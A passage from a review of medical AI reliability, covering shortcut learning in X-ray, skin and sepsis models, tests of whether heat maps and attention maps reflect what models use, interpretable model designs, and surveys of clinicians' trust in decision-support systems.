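| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network that scored 0.931 on the NIH and Mount Sinai films combined scored only 0.733 on the NIH films alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. The combined score was higher because the two sets had very different rates of pneumonia. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so about 91% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

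Networks can easily tell which of the hospitals a film came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films. The metal token technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right helped, but most regions of a typical film were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To check whether the pneumonia networks exploited this, the team assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new films from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score for the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the table, because the team changed only where the pneumonia patients came from. The Indiana figures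 are imprecise, though, since only 39 films there showed pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals' natural data did better in Indiana than either single-hospital network, but a hospital buying it could be misled into expecting a score of 0.931.

Training and testing at one hospital does not remove the problem. A network could also tell without error whether a portable film from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand. The network had 6,963,081 parameters, none of which was labelled to identify this difference.

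### COVID-19 films and surgical ink

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays, taking the X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of everyone else from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this method in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 COVID-19 X-rays from journal articles and websites and 112,120 other X-rays from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letter marking left or right, also separated the infected patients from the rest.

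The networks lost half of their predictive performance on films from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish films also did badly on the first collection, even though the Spanish films all came from one region. Simpler models had the same problem, so using a smaller network would not have fixed it.

The team then swapped the left-or-right markers between an infected patient's film and an uninfected patient's. The predicted odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a millionfold, and those for the infected patient fell to about 1/280 of their earlier value. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The test used only one pair of films, but nothing about either patient's lungs had changed. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable X-ray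 models that a review found one year into the pandemic.

External validation can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray beam passed through the chest, at both new and familiar hospitals. If more men than women are infected in both places, a network that relies partly on sex will pass the test at both.

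A similar problem affects the detection of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without (cited in Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*). Because hospitals everywhere use drains, the network could do well in many of them and still miss pneumothorax in untreated emergency patients, who need the diagnosis most.

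In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether a melanoma detector already approved as a medical device in Europe used surgical ink as a shortcut. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without and then with the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the harmless moles without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the images to remove the ink, it flagged 3.

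The same moles were tested with and without ink, so differences between patients cannot explain the result. Winkler and colleagues suspect that many of the melanomas in the training images had ink around them. The network caught all 23 melanomas with the ink and 22 without it, but a detector that raises its estimate for any inked mole will catch more melanomas simply because they are inked.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

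These failures also occur in software that hospitals have installed. Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores every inpatient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. A clinician who checked each patient once, at the first alert, would have had to see about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 cases the model caught, only 183 were patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

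The Epic Sepsis Model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. However, the study's alert threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

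Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found evidence that the model was relying on doctors' decisions. In 77,582 stays at the same hospital, its AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids or certain tests, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Some of that drop may be because the record holds little data early in a stay. But an order for antibiotics is a good sign that a doctor already suspects an infection, and a warning that depends on the order comes too late to help that doctor. Testing the model at more hospitals might not reveal this shortcut, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics for suspected sepsis.

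Epic's first model was a regression of the same general type as the three-input fever formula, so it was secret but not a black box. The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees and would be hard to follow even if Epic published it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in 227,091 hospital and emergency encounters at four health systems, after each system had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher at every site than the old model's, which ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

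The hospitals still could not have shared the same alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers evaluate the model per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version silently in 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Using each patient's highest score, as most studies do, gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Testing each hour's prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true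 one, which is closer to what a ward nurse would see. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy, cut the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could suppress a later correct one. These hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, which may have worsened all the results.

### Current image models

Recent X-ray models often rank patients well at a new hospital but still make serious errors there. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH films, one of them the older type that Zech and colleagues had used, and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The older type's average AUC on comparable findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because five radiologists had agreed on the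 labels there, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

The cut-offs for reporting a finding transferred much less well. At the NIH, the older network detected 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford, with the same cut-off, it detected one of 121, and the newer network detected none. This can happen if a change of equipment or patients lowers everyone's score by a similar amount. Sick patients still score higher than healthy ones, but nearly all of them fall below the cut-off. The AUC barely changes, so a hospital that had seen only the AUC would have had no warning. Sensitivity for some other findings rose, so the same software produced a different mix of errors at each hospital.

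Models can perform worse on patients from a later period, as well as on patients from other places. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 scored 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ended eleven months later.

Newer models that learn from both medical images and text also rely on shortcuts. Pedersen and colleagues tested one called MedCLIP by fitting a simple classifier to its image network. For pneumothorax, it scored 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner's group had found. But the drain labels were unreliable. Software had supplied them for patients without pneumothorax, and three of the five films the team inspected were labelled "no drain" but showed one. *What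 Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) raises the possibility that text makes the problem worse, because a hospital's reports can have distinctive wording just as its images can have distinctive features.

One remedy is to alter the training images. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray, so that developers can see whether a model responds to that disease or to something that usually accompanies it. Training on the altered films removed most of the shortcuts tested but introduced a new one. Each altered film had only one added disease, and the model began to underestimate a second disease whenever it detected a first. On films from other hospitals, models trained on far more patients still did better.

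Developers can test a chatbot in a similar way by rewording a medical question, or reordering its answer options, without changing the facts of the case. If the answer changes, something other than the medical facts affected it. Developers also need to repeat the original wording several times, because many language models choose words partly at random and may answer the same question differently.

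### Confidence scores and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Since nobody can inspect the reasoning, it would help if the system could warn the doctor when it was likely to be wrong. Most learned systems produce a probability, and a natural safeguard is to distrust answers near the cut-off. For that probability to be taken literally, the model must be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of pneumonia should have it. Pedersen and colleagues found that every version of their classifier was miscalibrated to some degree.

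A model can lose calibration in a new hospital even if it reads films as well as before. Suppose it was trained on patients of whom 1.2% had pneumonia, as at the NIH, and is then used in a hospital where 34.2% do. The odds that a patient has pneumonia, before anyone looks at the film, are about 43 times higher there. If the disease looks the same in both places, a film that the model rates at 10% should now be rated at about 83%, but the model will still rate it at 10% unless someone adjusts it.

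Chapagai and colleagues measured how well confidence, meaning a score's distance from the cut-off, separated right from wrong answers. Among the findings the networks reported, a correct one had higher confidence than a wrong one 61% to 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Confidence was the best single warning sign of an error in five of six comparisons. In Hanoi, 57% of the older network's reported findings were false alarms, and discarding the less confident half reduced that to 42% of the remainder.

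A model's confidence is especially unlikely to reveal errors caused by shortcuts. The ink in Winkler's photographs raised the network's melanoma scores. If a harmless mole already scored above the cut-off, the ink would make the false alarm look more certain.

Another kind of safeguard is a detector that checks the input rather than the answer. It summarises each new image as a set of numbers, often taken from inside the network, and raises a warning if they are far from those of the training images. It should catch gross mistakes, such as a skull X-ray given to software that reads chest X-rays. PadChest, a large Spanish collection of chest X-rays, contains a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

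Ordinary films from another hospital are harder to handle. Networks can recognise a film's origin almost perfectly, so a sensitive detector might flag every patient at the new site. Staff would then know that something had changed, but not whether it affected the model's performance. The films from Stanford and Hanoi both differed from the NIH films, yet average AUC fell at one site and rose at the other. A detector might also fail to flag an emergency patient whom the model misdiagnoses, such as one with a collapsed lung but no drain, because the training data included many films without drains.

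Developers can also search the training data for shortcuts before building a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each use only one feature, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate infected from uninfected patients, a diagnostic network could use the same feature. The method found that sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but found neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. It can find only the shortcuts that developers think to test for.

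Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. The advice is sensible, but it left Michigan without a usable prediction for the 30% of encounters with sepsis that met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count. Wong, Currey and colleagues had to leave these encounters out of their test.

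All of these figures describe software working alone. A dermatologist who sees ink around a mole may discount the software's warning, or may order the biopsy anyway to be safe. A nurse who has dismissed 24 false sepsis alerts may also dismiss the next alert, even though it is correct. An AUC doesn't measure these reactions, so estimating the harm from a model's errors requires watching clinicians use the model.

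## Tests of whether heat maps show what the model used

A radiologist who knew that a network had responded to the word PORTABLE, or to a chest drain, could disregard its answer. Developers offer heat maps so that doctors can check for this by seeing whether the colour lies on the lung or on the lettering. The check works only if the coloured regions are the ones the network used, which researchers can test without clinicians.

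### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods for making heat maps, developed on ordinary photographs. The method starts from the last layer that slides small grids of weights across the image. That layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. The user picks a diagnosis, such as pneumonia. For every number in every feature map, the software calculates the gradient, which is how fast the pneumonia score changes as that number increases slightly. It then multiplies each feature map by its average gradient, adds the results cell by cell, and sets any negative totals to zero.

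Suppose a network has only two feature maps, the two-by-two grids [1, 0; 0, 2] and [0, 3; 1, 0], where a semicolon separates the rows. Their weights are 0.5 and −0.2, so the second pattern counts against pneumonia. Multiplying each map by its weight gives [0.5, 0; 0, 1] and [0, −0.6; −0.2, 0], which add up to [0.5, −0.6; −0.2, 1]. Setting the negatives to zero leaves [0.5, 0; 0, 1]. The software stretches this grid over the X-ray, so the lower right quarter appears hottest and the upper left about half as hot.

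Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative cells because those parts of a photograph probably belong to another object, and the maps located objects less well when they were included. But a doctor may need that information. If the second weight in the example were −0.5, the cells would be [0.5, −1.5; −0.5, 1], and the evidence against pneumonia would outweigh the evidence for it, but the coloured picture would be the same. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in a common type of network, the sum of the cells before the negative ones are dropped rises and falls with the diagnosis score. Two patients with very different scores could therefore have identical heat maps.

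The maps are also coarse. In the X-ray network that Chapagai and colleagues tested, the last layer reduces a 320-by-320-pixel image to a 10-by-10 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. *Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning* describes this as a particular problem in mammography, where a very small lesion can decide the diagnosis.

Even a sharp and accurate heat map would show where the network responded, but not what it responded to or why. Ghassemi made this objection about the coloured patch of lung. *SCALE* (2026) makes a similar point about microscope slides of tumours, where the relevant features can be spread over the whole slide, so a location explains very little.

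### Scrambling the weights

If a heat map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took networks trained on everyday images and replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output. After each step, they redrew the heat map and compared it with the original. Once every layer is random, nothing the network learned remains, so a map that still looks the same cannot explain how the trained network reached its answers.

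Grad-CAM passed the test, as did the plain gradient method, which colours each pixel by how much a slight change in it would alter the score. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers, failed because it produced the same map no matter how many layers the team had scrambled. Its maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture and needs no training.

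Integrated gradients, which add up the gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one, gave a less clear result. The pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost immediately, but the shape of a bird remained visible after the team had scrambled several blocks of layers, so anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the scrambled network's map for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly assigned labels until the networks reproduced more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only have memorised its examples, and it does no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

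*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the scrambling test's result depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The study used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. With these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A failure on one set of images therefore does not rule a method out everywhere. A pass is even weaker evidence, since it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

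### Comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, brought the scrambling test to medicine and added three others. They trained networks on 10,675 chest X-rays labelled for collapsed lung and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia, and set four criteria for eight heat-map methods:

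- the map should mark the area that radiologists had outlined
- it should change when the weights are scrambled
- two networks of the same design, trained separately, should give similar maps
- two networks of different designs should also give similar maps

For the first criterion they used a score with a maximum of 1, which is higher when a map covers the outlined area and little else. They compared the heat maps with the output of networks trained specifically to locate the disease, and with a fixed mask, the same for every patient, made by averaging the outlines from earlier films.

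| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions instead of single pixels, located both diseases best. The other seven methods located pneumonia less well than a fixed mask that ignores the patient's X-ray. But XRAI failed the scrambling test for both diseases. Grad-CAM passed that test for both but did not beat the fixed mask for either. None of the eight methods met all four criteria.

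Guided backpropagation passed the scrambling test here, although it had failed when Adebayo and colleagues tested it. The pass mark was different. Here, a map passed if, after scrambling, it was less similar to the original than the maps of two randomly chosen films were to each other. Even so, the reversal supports the view that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task.

Some of the criteria are questionable tests of whether a map shows what the network used. Two networks trained separately may use different parts of an X-ray, and if they do, their maps should differ. A map that highlights a chest drain will score badly against an outline of the collapsed lung, even if the network used the drain. Arun and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their results are stronger evidence against the common practice of using heat maps to show where disease is than against the maps'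 ability to show what the network used.

The team that created CheXlocalize, a public collection of radiologists' outlines on X-rays from Stanford, compared how well heat maps and radiologists locate findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings, and three others drew their own to show how closely specialists agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven heat-map methods tested. Its overlap with the reference outlines was still 24% lower on average than the second group's, and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29% less often. Small and irregularly shaped findings were the hardest to locate, and for lung lesions the overlap was 76% lower. Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

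The networks detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the hottest point of the map lay on the device only 36% of the time. The map may have been wrong, or the network may have recognised the device from something beside it. Comparing the map with outlines cannot show which. Conversely, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that the structure of the image or the way software prepared it can make a map overlap a lesion even if the model did not use the lesion.

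### Hiding and altering parts of the image

A more direct test is to cover part of the image and see how much the model's score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with patches of 2,510 photographs. The correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM map was 0.254, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For guided backpropagation it was 0.168. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than its rivals, but 0.254 is still low for a map that a doctor might take literally. The test is also imperfect, because a blank square is unlike anything in the training images and may change the score even if the model wasn't using the part it covers.

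In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested heat maps by making subtle changes to images, using 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images. A good map should change when the prediction changes (sensitivity) and stay the same when the prediction does (robustness). They measured both with a coefficient that relates changes in the map to changes in the prediction. On the chest X-rays, the best scores among seven methods were only 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness.

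They also altered images so that the AUC of a company's research prototype fell by 8.6% while its heat maps stayed the same. Two radiologists who examined 270 pairs of films correctly identified the altered ones less than 45% of the time. The team designed the alterations to create a mismatch between map and prediction, so the results show how large that mismatch can be. It may be smaller on ordinary films. But accidental changes to an image can also affect heat maps. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explanation methods in medical imaging, reports that maps from guided backpropagation and one other method changed by more than 40% under slight noise.

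Hiding tests and overlap tests can favour different heat-map methods. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compared several methods on small images of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients. GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, had the highest overlap with pathologists' outlines, although its lead over SHAP could have been due to chance. SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the model's score among the pixels, came first when da Silva blanked out the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the predicted probability of cancer fell. The average fall was 0.61 for SHAP, 0.57 for GradCAM++ and 0.44 for plain Grad-CAM.

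A hospital that chose the maps its pathologists found most natural might therefore not get the most faithful ones. The overlap figures also come only from cancers the networks had correctly detected, so they don't show how a map looks when the network is wrong. In another comparison, on brain MRI and chest X-rays, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* found that random masks sometimes outperformed established methods on one of its two measures.

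### Vision-language models and pathology slides

Some newer models take an X-ray and a typed question, and answer in words. Their developers often explain the answer with an attention map. As the model computes each word, it assigns weights to pieces of its input, including patches of the image, in a step called attention. The map colours the patches with the highest weights.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested these maps by dividing each X-ray into 256 patches and hiding them one by one. In three versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, patches that received more attention had slightly less effect on the answer (correlations between −0.05 and −0.17). On a second collection of X-rays, the correlations were about +0.06. The map would not have helped a doctor find the patches that mattered in either case. The basic version's attention maps also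 overlapped less with the boxes radiologists had drawn around the findings (0.037) than with boxes placed at random far from them (0.052).

Another model, LLaVA-RAD, showed a positive correlation of 0.137. But it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received the question without the X-ray. A doctor could not have told from its heat maps that the X-ray had barely affected its answers.

Sadanandan and Behzadan included two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM to check that their tests could recognise a good map. The classifiers passed narrowly. Revealing an image piece by piece in the order given by one classifier's heat map scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. Grad-CAM maps therefore contain some information about what these networks use, but this result does not justify trusting the details of a particular map.

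A pathology slide is too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts it into hundreds or even tens of thousands of patches, gives each one an attention weight, and typically bases the diagnosis on the weighted average. The pathologist sees the weights as a heat map. In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) tested whether the diagnosis depends on the most heavily weighted patches, using nine model designs and nine collections of slides. When they kept only those patches, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell by 0.078. When they removed those patches and kept the rest, the score changed by only 0.033, so the models were more accurate using the lower-weighted patches than using the highest-weighted ones.

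This is partly because a slide can contain the same evidence in several places. In one collection of breast tissue, 73% of slides had at least two separate groups of patches that were each enough to preserve the model's answer. Removing one group makes little difference if another remains, so the small change of 0.033 does not prove that the highlighted patches were irrelevant. Repeated evidence explains the drop of 0.078 less easily. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that developers run scrambling and hiding tests on their own models and check that the maps are stable across hospitals.

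### Models built to give a location or a reason

If the doctor mainly wants to know where the abnormality is, developers can train a network to find it. A segmentation network labels every pixel as diseased or not, and a detection network draws boxes. Arun and colleagues recommend these networks over heat maps, and in their table the networks were clearly better. Training them requires radiologists to outline the disease on thousands of films, which is slow and expensive. A box from one network also does not explain another network's diagnosis, but it gives the doctor a place to look and a claim she can check. If the two networks disagree, she knows the film needs a closer reading.

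Prototype networks compare a new image with past cases as part of calculating the diagnosis. During training, the network stores a set of prototypes, each tied to a small patch of a training image, such as the ragged edge of a known cancer. It then compares every region of a new image with every prototype and keeps the best match for each prototype. The score for a diagnosis is a weighted sum of these matches. For example, a match of 0.9 with the ragged edge, at a weight of 2, adds 1.8 to the cancer score. The doctor can see both patches side by side, with the number.

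These matches are the basis of the score, unlike a heat map added afterwards. But how the network measures similarity is still opaque. It might match two patches because both show a ragged edge or because both come from the same scanner, which blurs images slightly. Testers can investigate by changing one property at a time, such as sharpness, and checking whether the patches still match. Da Silva describes the accuracy of the best-known design, ProtoPNet, as competitive but did not include it in the comparison, and notes that developers have to alter and retrain a model to use it. That is a serious obstacle if a regulator has already cleared the model.

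A third design first predicts named clinical signs and then calculates the diagnosis from those signs alone. Suppose a skin model estimates the chance that a mole has an irregular border (0.9), several colours (0.8) and a whitish-blue veil (0.1), and then applies this invented formula:

score = −3 + 2 × border + 2 × colours + 1.5 × veil

The score is 0.55, which the logistic function converts to a 63% probability of melanoma. A dermatologist who sees only one colour can set the colour sign to zero, which lowers the probability to 26%. No heat map lets her correct the model's reasoning this way. She can also follow every number in the second step, as MYCIN's users could.

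The first step is as opaque as any other image network. The number labelled "several colours" may partly reflect surgical ink, and the formula would not show this. Specialists also have to label the signs in the training images, and the model loses accuracy if the list of signs omits something important. Arun and colleagues similarly argue that when a network first computes features such as shape and texture, its explanations can be no more reliable than those features.

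Reviews make stronger claims about how much accuracy these designs lose than the measurements justify. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes a fundamental trade-off between performance and transparency, but it reviews other work and does not measure the trade-off itself. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that few researchers had tried readable designs on whole slides.

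Li and Su added a component that selects patches by comparing them with eight written descriptions, such as "gland formation" and "necrotic tumor cells". Average F1 rose by 0.024 across their models and slide collections. Random or shuffled descriptions worked barely better than none, while descriptions specific to the disease made the selected patches more necessary to the answer. An ordinary network still makes the final diagnosis from the selected patches, so these results do not show that a model restricted to named signs would be equally accurate.

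### Finding a shortcut and checking one patient

The strongest argument for heat maps is that they are useful to developers. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, and it classified 82% of new photographs correctly. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The team then counted the training photographs and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%.

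*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined heat maps for infected patients in Leeds. Grad-CAM consistently highlighted relevant areas, often the lower lungs. The finer gradient maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations on the films, which the models may have been using as shortcuts.

A developer can use an unreliable heat map because it only has to suggest something to test. If she looks at hundreds of maps and many highlight wires, she can cover the wires or retrain the network, much as DeGrave's team swapped the left-or-right markers. If the maps were misleading, the experiment will show it, and she will have lost some time. A doctor, however, has one map for one patient and no chance to run the experiment. Some shortcuts also have no location in the image, so a network that relies on the sharpness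 of a film or on signs of the patient's sex may produce a map that looks entirely normal.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heat map can help show if a finding is correct in a single patient. For each finding their networks reported, they calculated how strongly the heat map was concentrated on the chest, with 1 meaning that the colour was spread evenly over the film. If good placement were a sign of a correct answer, correct findings should have had higher values than false alarms more often than the 50% expected by chance. With the older type of network and Grad-CAM, a correct finding had a higher value than a false alarm 48% of the time at the NIH, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi.

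Typical values were between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct findings and false alarms. Roughly half to two-thirds of the network's reported findings were wrong, depending on the hospital, but fewer than 3% of its reported findings had a map with a value below 1. A doctor who relied on colour outside the chest as a warning would almost never have received one. The maps had passed the scrambling test, so they did depend on what the network had learned. But false alarms also come from something in the image that resembles disease, usually in the chest.

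The model's confidence was only a modest guide to its errors, and adding the heat-map measure never improved error detection by more than 0.011 in AUC. In Hanoi, adding it made detection worse for the older network. After accounting for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so a warning rule tuned at the NIH adjusted for the maps in the wrong direction in Hanoi. Two other heat-map methods showed the same shift between the sites.

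The measure would rate a heat map as well placed even if it highlighted the wrong lung. A radiologist might notice that mistake, but only by reading the film herself.

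## Surveys and interviews on what clinicians trust

A doctor may want a heat map even if it reveals little about what the network used. Computational tests cannot measure such preferences, so researchers have been asking doctors about them since the time of MYCIN.

### Stanford doctors in 1980

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about programs that advise on diagnosis and treatment. Of these, 85 had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 came from a group of 149 Stanford faculty members and local doctors who had not registered, a response rate of 41%. Nearly half of all respondents had no experience with computers.

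One part of the questionnaire listed 15 statements about what such a program should do. The physicians marked each on a five-point scale from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (+2). These are eight of the average ratings:

| A consultation program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show that it understands its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
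| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thinking | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The statement about explanation had the highest average rating, and the doctors' ratings of it varied the least. This doesn't show that they valued explanation above accuracy, because both statements about accuracy required perfection. A doctor could reject those two and still insist that a program be right as often as a specialist, a standard that none of the 15 statements included.

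Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. This conclusion goes beyond their data, because respondents never had to choose between an accurate program that gave no reasons and a less accurate one that did. Rudin and London disagree about that choice, and the survey supports neither.

Fifteen physicians and computer scientists who worked on consultation programs taught the tutorial, and half of the attendees completed the questionnaire again afterwards. Learning about the programs mainly led these attendees to demand more of the programs. Their average rating across the 15 demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of the demands did not change. They were no more willing than before to accept medical uses of computers, perhaps because most had been willing from the start, and their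 expectations about the effects on medical practice did not change significantly.

Bjelogrlic and colleagues saw a similar change in a recent series of workshops on transparency. Beforehand, participants mostly wanted to know a system's sources and whether AI was in use at all. Afterwards, they asked for traceable outputs, audits, human oversight and documentation. The number reporting low trust fell from six of 29 to two of 22, but the team did not match answers by person, so some participants who first reported low trust may not have answered the second time.

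### Doctors and nurses who used HELP

Most of the Stanford physicians had never used the programs they were judging. Staff at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, by contrast, had worked for years with HELP, a hospital-wide record system that also applied rules to patients' data and warned of dangers such as drug interactions. *Evaluation of User Acceptance of a Clinical Expert System* (Gardner and Lundsgaarde, 1994) reports survey answers from 246 of the hospital's 360 attending physicians in 1989 and 374 of its 960 nurses in 1990.

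Both the physicians and the nurses considered computerised decision support useful. The physicians did not think it would increase their legal liability or reduce their decision-making power, though they worried more than the nurses that computers would lead to outside monitoring. When asked to rank ten features, 132 physicians put looking up laboratory results first and only 20 chose the pharmacy alerts. They seem to have valued HELP more for the data it gave them than for its advice.

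The questionnaire had no questions about explanations, but it included a blank page for comments, which 99 physicians used. Fifteen asked for more training, seven wanted access from home or the office, and five complained that the system was slow. None of the main categories of comment concerned the reasons behind the advice. The comments are useful evidence because no question prompted them, but they do not show that HELP's users would have accepted an opaque system, because a doctor can often quickly check a warning about two interacting drugs.

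Staff who used HELP routinely, such as those in intensive care, were more satisfied with it. Gardner and Lundsgaarde infer that experience is the best way to overcome resistance. But staff who liked HELP could also have chosen to use it more, or it may have been more useful in intensive care. Gardner had helped to build the system, and the physicians' names were on their forms, which may have discouraged criticism.

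### Rating imaginary systems

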